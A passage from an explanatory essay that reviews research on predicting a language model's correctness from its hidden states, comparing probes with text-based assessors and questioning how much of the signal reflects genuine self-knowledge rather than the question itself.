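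Now suppose the hidden state also contains a signal that is on for 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, in both groups alike. Together, the group and the signal divide the questions into four kinds:

| Group | Signal | Share of questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | On | 34% | 0.94 |
| Harder | On | 22% | 0.73 |
| Easier | Off | 16% | 0.50 |
| Harder | Off | 28% | 0.14 |

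Ranking the questions by these success rates raises the AUROC to 0.867. The usable information rises from 0.12 to 0.35 bits, out of 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each label. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines conditional usable information, which measures how much one variable adds when a predictor already has another. Here the signal adds about 0.23 bits to the information the group provides.

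A model's hidden states may show whether it recognises a name. An embedding of "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" shows that the question is about a player's date of birth, but it may not show whether the subject model has learned anything about this player. A text-based assessor could learn which names the model recognises, but it might have to do so one name at a time, and most names in new questions would be missing from its training data. The hidden states may also show whether the model has already retrieved the fact by the end of the question.

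### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals of the first kind in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

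They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. To find general features, they looked for those that separated known from unknown names well even on the type of name where they did worst. One of the best features was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

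A feature that correlates with knowledge might not affect what the model does. To test this, the researchers used the chat version of the smaller model and 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally refused to answer. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its hidden states while it processed the question, and used random features as a control. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one case led the model to invent an answer about the non-existent Wilson Brown.

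The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so this test shows that the feature can cause refusals but not how much it normally contributes to them. A second test gives better evidence of its normal role. The researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

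Refusing to answer is different from answering wrongly, but the features also affect how the model recalls facts. In these models, early layers gather a name's tokens into a single vector. In later layers, attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy facts from that vector to the end of the prompt. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them give less weight even to names the model knew.

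The researchers also looked for features that directly predict wrong answers. They used the hidden state just before the answer and left out questions the model refused to answer. In an older 2-billion-parameter chat model, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, it was most active in passages about things unknown or undisclosed, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. They didn't compare this feature with a predictor that uses only the question, so the result doesn't show that the hidden state predicts errors better. They also caution that this self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts.

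### Training a model to predict P(IK)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to predict their own success. They call the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, is long out of date, but the experiment's design influenced later probes.

They sampled 30 answers to each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then attached an extra output to the model and trained it to predict these labels from the last token of the question. Unlike training a probe, this also changed the model's own weights.

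The table gives the results for the largest model. A question counts as a success if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four kinds | Brier score, trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (finish a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
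| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four kinds are those in the first four rows, so GSM8K was new to the model in both cases. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well but was poorly calibrated on them. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering "50 per cent". Like question-based assessors, it needed training on similar questions to give reliable probabilities.

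P(IK) responded sensibly to some additions to the prompt that were absent from its training. The model estimated an 18 per cent chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78 per cent chance when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. The training data contained no such articles, so the model hadn't simply learned that questions with articles are easier. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), even when they were incorrect, though correct hints raised it more.

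### Asking the model for a forecast

Someone who can't read a model's hidden states can still ask it how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports systematic overconfidence, on tasks with many steps.

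In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine paid programming jobs, one after another. The model could do about half of them, and it gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. It could see the results of the jobs it had already taken. All the models remained overconfident, though several learned to turn down more jobs and so made more money.

Success on simple factual questions doesn't seem to be much easier to forecast. The six open models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested gave a confidence score for each TriviaQA question, and these scores had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.64.

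A model's hidden states can contain a useful signal even when its stated forecast is poor. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, although its internal features distinguished known names from unknown ones. The model has to turn an internal signal into words, and its training may not have taught it to do so accurately.

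How a model is asked to rate itself also affects how well its ratings predict failure. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their work on 38 tasks. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. On the standard tasks, the best rating's AUROC averaged 8 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence's. But the models gave these ratings after answering, so the ratings weren't advance predictions. In a separate experiment, reflecting on effort before answering helped some models decide which questions to skip.

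Past results can also improve a forecast. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict whether a language-model judge would grade their answers "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, but many improved greatly when the prompt included a "report card" with the model's most common grade on each of five datasets. However, a model could use the report card without any insight into the particular question. Like a simple assessor, it could work out which dataset the question resembles and repeat the grade listed for it.

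### Token probabilities on the prompt

A language model also assigns a probability to each token of the question as it processes the text. These probabilities reveal more about its internal processing than a stated forecast does, but much less than a hidden state with thousands of numbers. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) used them to predict errors on tasks involving idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech, such as deciding whether a sentence uses an idiom literally or figuratively.

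The main measure is surprisal, −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens). A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The other measures are entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and two variants of surprisal and entropy. A logistic regression or a small neural network received the average and maximum of each measure for each sentence. Another version also used measurements of the idiom itself and the words around it, which requires someone to mark where the idiom is.

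The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that the language model got wrong with the share of its errors that were flagged. F1 depends heavily on the error rate e. A predictor that flags every question gets 2e/(1 + e) without distinguishing between questions. The table compares this baseline with the neural network's results on DICE, a set of idiom questions.

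| Subject model | Error rate | Flag everything | Average log-probability only | Whole-sentence measures | With idiom marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.3% | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% | 61.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 46.4 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 38.3 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.3% | 28.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

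Mi and colleagues emphasize that their full set of measures improves on simpler ones, such as the average log-probability, and the improvement is large for the bigger models. But the full set clearly beat a baseline that flags every answer as wrong only for Llama-3.2-3B, and there the average log-probability did nearly as well. Some of the highest scores in the study mean very little. For Llama-3.2-1B on one set of metonymy questions, the F1 was 98.9, exactly what the baseline would score, because the model was wrong 97.8 per cent of the time.

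A low F1 doesn't prove that the token probabilities are useless, since a different threshold for flagging errors might have raised it. AUROC would have avoided this problem. Still, token probabilities are probably less useful than hidden states because they measure how predictable a question's wording is, and a question about an obscure person can have ordinary wording.

### Randomness and difficulty

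In the puzzle, the model always picks its most likely next token. If it samples at random instead, its answer also depends on random choices made after it reads the question, and neither the question's text nor the hidden state at that point contains any information about them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

Researchers can reduce this effect by sampling many answers and predicting the success rate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) still estimates P(IK) this way, from 20 answers per question. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers is typically off by about 0.11. A high success rate also doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. If asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, an example Kadavath and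 colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

Randomness limits every predictor equally, so it isn't an objection to hidden states in particular. A more serious objection is that a probe may only be detecting how hard the question is. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a language model's hidden states represent the meaning of a text in detail. A probe could therefore outperform an assessor just because the subject model represents the question's meaning better than the embedding model does. The probe could also learn patterns specific to its training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on different narrow datasets mostly learned unrelated directions, which suggests that some of them relied on such patterns.

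Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks. This difference can't come from the questions alone, but it could reflect a general tendency of larger models to give lower ratings, even if no model could identify the particular questions it would get wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues tested the objection with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training data. They compared the models' forecasts on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 to the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages for the same two groups were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model's forecasts therefore reflected its own knowledge, but only slightly. Since each model had trained on its own success labels,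 an ordinary assessor trained on those labels might have learned the same difference.

They then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own:

| AUROC | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted model A's success as well as A did, while A was 0.026 worse than B at predicting B's success. Most of what each model learned about its own success was therefore available to another model given the same questions. B's small advantage could come from self-knowledge, but one pair of models is too few to rule out chance.

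## Do probes on hidden states beat assessors on the same questions?

When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes and assessors on the same questions, the probes did better only on questions unlike the training data. Both were trained on trivia. On new trivia questions, the better assessor had a higher AUROC than the probe for all six subject models. On questions about cities and people's birth years, which were absent from the training data, the probe had the higher AUROC for all six. The researchers conclude that hidden states contain a signal that isn't in the question's meaning. Their results don't establish this, because the probes and assessors differed in more than their source of information.

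### A probe made from two averages

The probe scores a question by the position of its hidden state along the line between two averages, one for the questions the model got wrong (μ_false) and one for those it got right (μ_true). The direction of that line is w = μ_true − μ_false. With μ as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new question whose hidden state at the last token of the prompt is h is

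score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but the calculation works the same way with two. Suppose two questions that the model got right have hidden states (3, 3) and (5, 1), and two that it got wrong have (0, −1) and (2, −3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, −2). Their difference, w = (3, 4), has length 5, and their midpoint is (2.5, 0). A new question at (4.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (2, 1), so its score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. Another at (1.5, −1) scores −1.4, so the probe ranks it as less likely to be answered correctly.

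This difference-of-means probe takes less than three minutes to train on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. But it doesn't account for how much each number varies among questions with the same result. If the first number in the example varied widely because it mostly reflected the topic, it would add a lot of noise to the score. A standard correction divides each part of w by its variance. With variances of 9 and 1, (3, 4) becomes (0.33, 4), so the first number has little effect on the score.

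In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Kazei found this problem in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B when comparing questions the model refused to answer with questions it got wrong. The difference of means partly reflected the topic and how recent the events were, while a logistic regression concentrated on the model's usual opening words for a refusal. But in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto found that the difference of means matched logistic regression at judging whether a proposed answer to a medical question was correct.

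### Six models and six sets of questions

The subject models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. All are much weaker than today's leading models. Their prompts included three solved examples.

| Dataset | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60,000 | What are the four holy books of Hinduism called? |
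| Cities | 10,000 | Which country is Hungerford in? |
| Notable People | 16,000 | What year was Thabo Mbeki born? |
| Medals | 9,000 | Which country won the men's team gymnastics gold in 1948? |
| Arithmetic | 6,000 | What is 5 plus 2? |
| GSM8K | 8,000 | A word problem about selling clips to friends |

None of the questions are multiple choice, so the models could rarely succeed by guessing.

A separate probe can be trained on each layer of a language model. The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to find the best layer for each subject model, testing every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the two larger ones. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. They then used each model's best layer for all the other datasets.

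They also trained two assessors for each subject model, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, with OpenAI text embeddings as input. They trained the probes and assessors on four fifths of the remaining trivia questions. The test sets were the last fifth and a fifth of each other dataset, and they averaged the results over five such splits. As a third method, which needs no training, they asked each subject model for a percentage confidence that it could answer the question correctly.

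### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The AUROCs on new trivia questions were as follows:

| Subject model | Probe | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.619 |
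| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.515 |

XGBoost beat the probe by 0.027 to 0.112. The paper calls logistic regression the better assessor and includes only that assessor in its main results, which makes the probe look more competitive on trivia than it was. But logistic regression was better only on most of the unfamiliar questions.

The next table shows the AUROCs on the other datasets. Each cell gives the probe's figure first and then that of the better assessor.

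| Subject model | Cities | Notable People | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 / 0.663 | 0.722 / 0.630 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.858 / 0.528 | 0.534 / 0.558 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.880 / 0.672 | 0.708 / 0.583 | 0.770 / 0.568 | 0.835 / 0.449 | 0.499 / 0.573 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.842 / 0.708 | 0.800 / 0.723 | 0.586 / 0.622 | 0.837 / 0.506 | 0.601 / 0.584 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.879 / 0.663 | 0.825 / 0.709 | 0.638 / 0.601 | 0.847 / 0.458 | 0.552 / 0.576 |
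| Mistral 7B | 0.880 / 0.710 | 0.760 / 0.673 | 0.645 / 0.638 | 0.782 / 0.493 | 0.579 / 0.559 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.840 / 0.682 | 0.680 / 0.623 | 0.670 / 0.626 | 0.844 / 0.498 | 0.578 / 0.598 |

The probe led by 0.069 to 0.216 on Cities and by 0.057 to 0.125 on Notable People. (The paper's text gives other ranges, such as 10 to 22 points for Notable People, which don't match its tables.) Results were closer on Medals, where the probe was clearly ahead for Llama 3.3 70B, about level for Mistral 7B and behind for Qwen 2.5 7B.

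The largest gaps were on arithmetic, where the assessors did no better than guessing. They were trained on trivia questions, so they couldn't have learned that "What is 531 times 955?" is harder than "What is 5 plus 2?"

On GSM8K, no method did much better than chance, and the better assessor beat the probe for four of the six models. The solved examples in the prompt gave only a final number, so they did little to elicit step-by-step solutions.

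Stated confidence was usually a poor predictor. For two of the models, its AUROC was almost exactly 0.5 on several datasets, probably because they gave nearly every question the same percentage. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat both assessors on all five unfamiliar datasets, and on arithmetic it also beat the probe, by 0.913 to 0.835.

The probe's result on arithmetic partly reflects the choice of layer. At layer 32, the trivia probe for Llama 3.3 70B would have had an AUROC of 0.979 on arithmetic. But the researchers could identify that layer only by using the arithmetic answers, so comparing this figure with stated confidence would be unfair. Still, it suggests that the best layer for trivia can be a poor choice for other questions.

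### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

The researchers also tested how well the probe classified questions with a threshold chosen on trivia. On Cities, the results were:

| Subject model | AUROC of trivia probe | Accuracy with trivia threshold | Accuracy of probe trained on Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.732 | 55.1% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.880 | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.842 | 51.5% | 76.2% |
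| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.879 | 61.2% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.880 | 77.1% | 81.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.840 | 50.0% | 77.4% |

These figures are probably balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on questions the model answered correctly and its accuracy on those it answered incorrectly. On GSM8K, the trivia probe scored 50.0 to 50.3 per cent for every model, although the models' success rates ranged from 11 to 44 per cent. A probe that puts every question in the same class always has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, but its ordinary accuracy would vary with the model's success rate.

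For Ministral 8B, the probe ranked the Cities questions well but classified them no better than chance. This can happen when the hidden states for a new kind of question all shift in the same direction. If every score in the two-number example fell by 3, the scores of 2 and −1.4 would become −1 and −4.4. Their order would be unchanged, but both would be below the threshold of zero, so the probe would predict wrong answers to both questions. A user would need some graded answers from the new dataset to reset the threshold.

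On GSM8K, a new threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the trivia probe's ranking was also poor. But probes trained on GSM8K itself were 65 to 67 per cent accurate, so the hidden states did contain some information about success on these problems, in a direction that the trivia probe missed.

### What the direction represents

As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to train a useful probe, which the researchers argue supports the idea of a single direction for correctness. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 160 examples to 2,560 cuts that error to a quarter. Probes needed fewer examples for larger subject models, and the most examples for arithmetic. The researchers didn't vary the amount of training data for the assessors, so their results don't show how much data a probe saves compared with an assessor.

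Most of the directions found by probes trained on narrow datasets were nearly at right angles to one another, which is evidence against a single direction shared across datasets. The exceptions were Cities and Notable People, whose directions were also closer to the trivia direction. The researchers think the trivia direction transfers best because trivia questions are varied and so contain fewer cues specific to one dataset.

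*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives further evidence for this explanation. A correctness probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training the probe on several datasets together improved transfer for all five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 42 and 33 percentage points on two of the datasets.

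Two nearly orthogonal directions can still rank questions similarly because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. In Kazei's study, two directions 81 degrees apart both separated Qwen3-1.7B's refusals from its wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.944 and 0.895. Testing a probe on another dataset is therefore a better way to check for a shared signal than measuring the angle between directions.

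A probe's performance can drop more on a new dataset than on a new subject. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on questions from one medical exam. The AUROC fell by about 0.03 on medical specialties left out of training, and by about 0.10 when they rewrote the questions in other styles. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on questions from two other exam collections. These probes evaluated a proposed answer, so the drops may differ for probes that predict success in advance.

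Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for a specific answer. The trivia probe scored these questions even lower than the ones the models attempted and got wrong, so the researchers suggest that the direction also represents confidence.

Part of the probe's success may therefore come from predicting refusals, which count as failures. The model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so that state may well indicate that "I don't know" is coming. Kazei tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 31.5 per cent of the trivia questions. Leaving out the refusals reduced the probe's lead over predictors based on the question's text from 21.3 to 17.7 percentage points, so most of the lead came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

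The direction could reflect Mistral 7B's confidence, but it could also reflect how well known a person is, which would help predict almost any model's success. Among the model's correct birth years, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and those of the actors Jim Carter and David Keith had some of the lowest. The model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, with one of the highest scores for a wrong answer.

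### Later tests against text-based predictors

Kazei's study is the closest thing to a replication. Kazei trained probes on three small models and compared them with the strongest of several simple text-based predictors, which used word frequencies and features such as length. This comparison used equal numbers of successes and failures, so a constant guess would score 50 per cent. In a separate test, Kazei trained a probe on one of three datasets and applied it unchanged to the other two. The figures are differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

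| Subject model | Lead over text, TriviaQA | Lead over text, PopQA | Lead over constant guess, same dataset | Lead over constant guess, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not tested | Not tested | 13.1 | −7.0 |

PopQA consists of factual questions made from Wikidata, a public database. The other dataset in the transfer test was Kazei's own set of 784 questions, many of them about recent events.

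Kazei's probes beat the text-based predictors on trivia, whereas XGBoost beat the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The results most likely differ because Kazei's text-based predictors were much weaker. They had no embeddings and learned from a few hundred questions, while the earlier assessors learned from tens of thousands. Word frequencies can't reveal much about a subject that never appears in the training questions. A probe may therefore be the better choice when graded answers are scarce, even on familiar questions, but neither study compared probes with embedding assessors across different amounts of training data.

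The transfer results support the earlier finding for Llama but not for the other two models. Some of the failures could be due to the threshold. For example, after training on Kazei's dataset, Gemma's probe was right on only 38.3 per cent of PopQA questions, while always making the same prediction would have been right on 80.2 per cent. Kazei measured accuracy, not AUROC, so the probe may still have ranked the questions reasonably well.

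Size doesn't seem to explain Llama's advantage, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but its probe led the text-based predictors by only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is Meta's training, which taught Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. If so, the quality of the internal signal would depend on how a model was trained. But the Llama and Qwen models differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of this training.

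Probes do better on mathematics when they train on mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on three maths-capable models and averaged the results over three sets of problems. When the models answered once at temperature zero, the AUROCs were:

| Subject model | Probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
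| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The probe won for the two specialist models but lost to question length for the general one. Lugoloobi and colleagues credit supervised training for the difference between their results and the weak GSM8K figures above. But the difference-of-means probe is also supervised, because it uses success labels to form the two averages, so the choice of training questions is a more likely reason. For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe and 0.657 for prompt length, another weak baseline.

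### Is the signal missing from the question?

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe's signal is "not present in the surface semantics of the question alone". Their results on Cities and Notable People support this if it means that an assessor trained on trivia could not extract the signal from an OpenAI embedding, but they don't show that the question itself lacks the information.

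On trivia, however, XGBoost predicted success better from embeddings than the probe did from hidden states. This shows that the embeddings contained a great deal of information about success, but not that they contained more than the hidden states, because XGBoost is a far more flexible classifier than the probe's difference of means. An assessor trained on arithmetic would probably do well, since the size of the numbers and the operation are visible in the text.

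A fair test would change the source of information and keep the classifier fixed. The experiment covered only three of the nine combinations below.

| Input | Difference of means | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model's hidden state | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Another language model's hidden state | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| OpenAI text embedding | Not tested | Tested | Tested |

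The assessor's AUROC depends on its classifier. With the same embeddings, replacing XGBoost with logistic regression lowered the AUROC on trivia for every subject model but raised it on Notable People by 0.067 to 0.115. That gain is about as large as the probe's lead over logistic regression on Notable People, so an even simpler assessor, such as a difference of means on the embeddings, might have closed much of the gap. The choice of classifier explains the probe's lead less well on Cities, where the same replacement raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.084 and the lead was usually much larger.

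The choice of model that supplies the input vectors can also affect the result, even when self-knowledge can't be involved. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. A probe on its hidden states told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.642 for a text encoder.

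Whether a conclusion follows depends entirely on the text, so the model's processing had only made the text's information easier to use. Hidden states from a different model, Phi-3.5, did even better, with an AUROC of 0.990. The text encoder was small, producing 768 numbers, so OpenAI's embedding might have done better.

The routing experiments of Torti and colleagues suggest that hidden states can also transfer better for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. They used one Qwen model's hidden states to help choose between many models. These hidden states placed a question near others with the same answer format more often than embeddings from a text encoder of about the same size did, though this didn't fully explain the better routing. When the router looked up similar questions, the gains were 0.039 on one collection of benchmarks and 0.020 on the other. With a linear rule, which is closer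 to the classifiers of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they were only 0.011 and 0.004.

The most important missing comparison is between the subject model's hidden states and those of another model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) provides it, using the same type of classifier throughout. On full sets of factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted whether it would answer correctly only slightly better than those of an embedding model of similar size.

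## Does the extra signal come from the model's self-knowledge or from the question?

Most of the extra signal comes from the question, since another language model's hidden states usually predict whether a model will answer correctly about as well as the model's own hidden states do. On factual questions, a small part of the signal is probably specific to the model. That part seems to reflect whether the model is recalling something, which is different from whether the answer is true.

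A probe might predict whether a model will get the actor Jim Carter's birth year right. We can't tell from its AUROC whether the probe is using his fame, which matters for almost any model, or a sign that this particular model has stored the date.

Only the sign that the model has stored the date would count as privileged knowledge. This is information about a model's own correctness that is in its hidden states and that an outside observer who sees the question can't recover. Almost nothing fits this definition if it is taken literally, because an observer with a copy of the model could run it and get the same information. Researchers therefore choose a particular observer, usually another language model of similar size. They train a self-probe on the subject model's hidden states and an external probe on the other model's, using the same success labels, and compare the two probes.

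That test can be too easy if the other model is a poor predictor. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter criterion, from Song and others, which requires a model to beat every method an outsider could run with the same compute or less. In the self-report tasks that paper studied, a linear probe on the vectors entering the first layer did as well as the models' own reports.

### Subtracting what the question gives away

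Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in a hidden state into a question side and a model side. The question side includes anything a careful reader could notice, such as the subject or format, and the model side includes whether this model has the fact it needs. They describe several shortcuts that let a probe do well using only the question side.

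One problem is an incomplete answer key. In ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If a model answers "mathematics", its answer is labelled a failure. Because of such gaps in the key, a probe can learn that questions about someone's field of work tend to end in failure.

The domain of the question is another shortcut. In many ParaRel domains, Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so recognising the domain is often enough to predict whether an answer will be correct. But a model that is weak on history may still answer many questions about Abraham Lincoln correctly, and a probe that has learned to predict wrong answers for history questions will miss this.

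The type of question also helps predict whether the model will answer correctly, because some types are easier to get right by guessing. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B answered 73 per cent of the yes/no questions correctly and 40 per cent of those that ask for a number.

Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. They use sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times smaller than Llama 3 8B. It can distinguish a geography question from a film question but can store very few facts. They train a small neural network, which is an ordinary assessor, on sBERT's embeddings to predict whether Llama will answer correctly, and call its accuracy the Approximate Question-side Effect. They then train the same kind of network on Llama's hidden states and treat the difference in accuracy as the model's awareness of its own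 knowledge.

They also repeated the test with some shortcuts removed, either by leaving out question types that are easy to guess or by testing on domains absent from training. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, with differences computed from the unrounded figures.

| Questions | sBERT | Probe on Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
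| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

HotpotQA contains factual questions that combine several facts, and Explain asks for a description of a named person, place or work. (Two figures are uncertain. The paper prints a difference of 0.085 for the original Mintaka questions, which doesn't match its own AUROCs, and it gives sBERT's AUROC on the original HotpotQA questions as 0.701 in one place and 0.684 in another.)

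On the original ParaRel questions, sBERT, a tiny model with no access to Llama, has a lead over guessing that is 84 per cent as large as the probe's. The probe's AUROC of 0.888 therefore doesn't show by itself that Llama has excellent self-knowledge.

Kazei found an even smaller advantage for the probe with a different control. The questions came from a few categories that differed greatly in difficulty, and Kazei gave the text-based predictors each question's category. The probe was then only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based predictor over all the questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on questions about obscure subjects. Both differences are within the variation between test splits.

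### Do the two parts add up?

The subtraction is valid only if the AUROC of a probe on the whole hidden state is roughly the AUROC from the question side plus the AUROC from the model side, but AUROCs don't add up that way.

The invented example used earlier to illustrate usable information shows the problem. Knowing whether a question was in the easier or the harder group gave an AUROC of 0.708, and adding the signal from the hidden state raised it to 0.867. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.159 as the signal's contribution. But the signal alone had an AUROC of 0.80, which is 0.30 above guessing. If the groups had been equally difficult, subtraction would have given the full 0.30 for the same signal.

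The difference therefore tends to grow when the question becomes less informative, even if the model-side signal stays the same. On ParaRel, the difference doubled when the domains were new. Seo and colleagues infer that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. That may be true, but less informative questions alone could produce the same increase.

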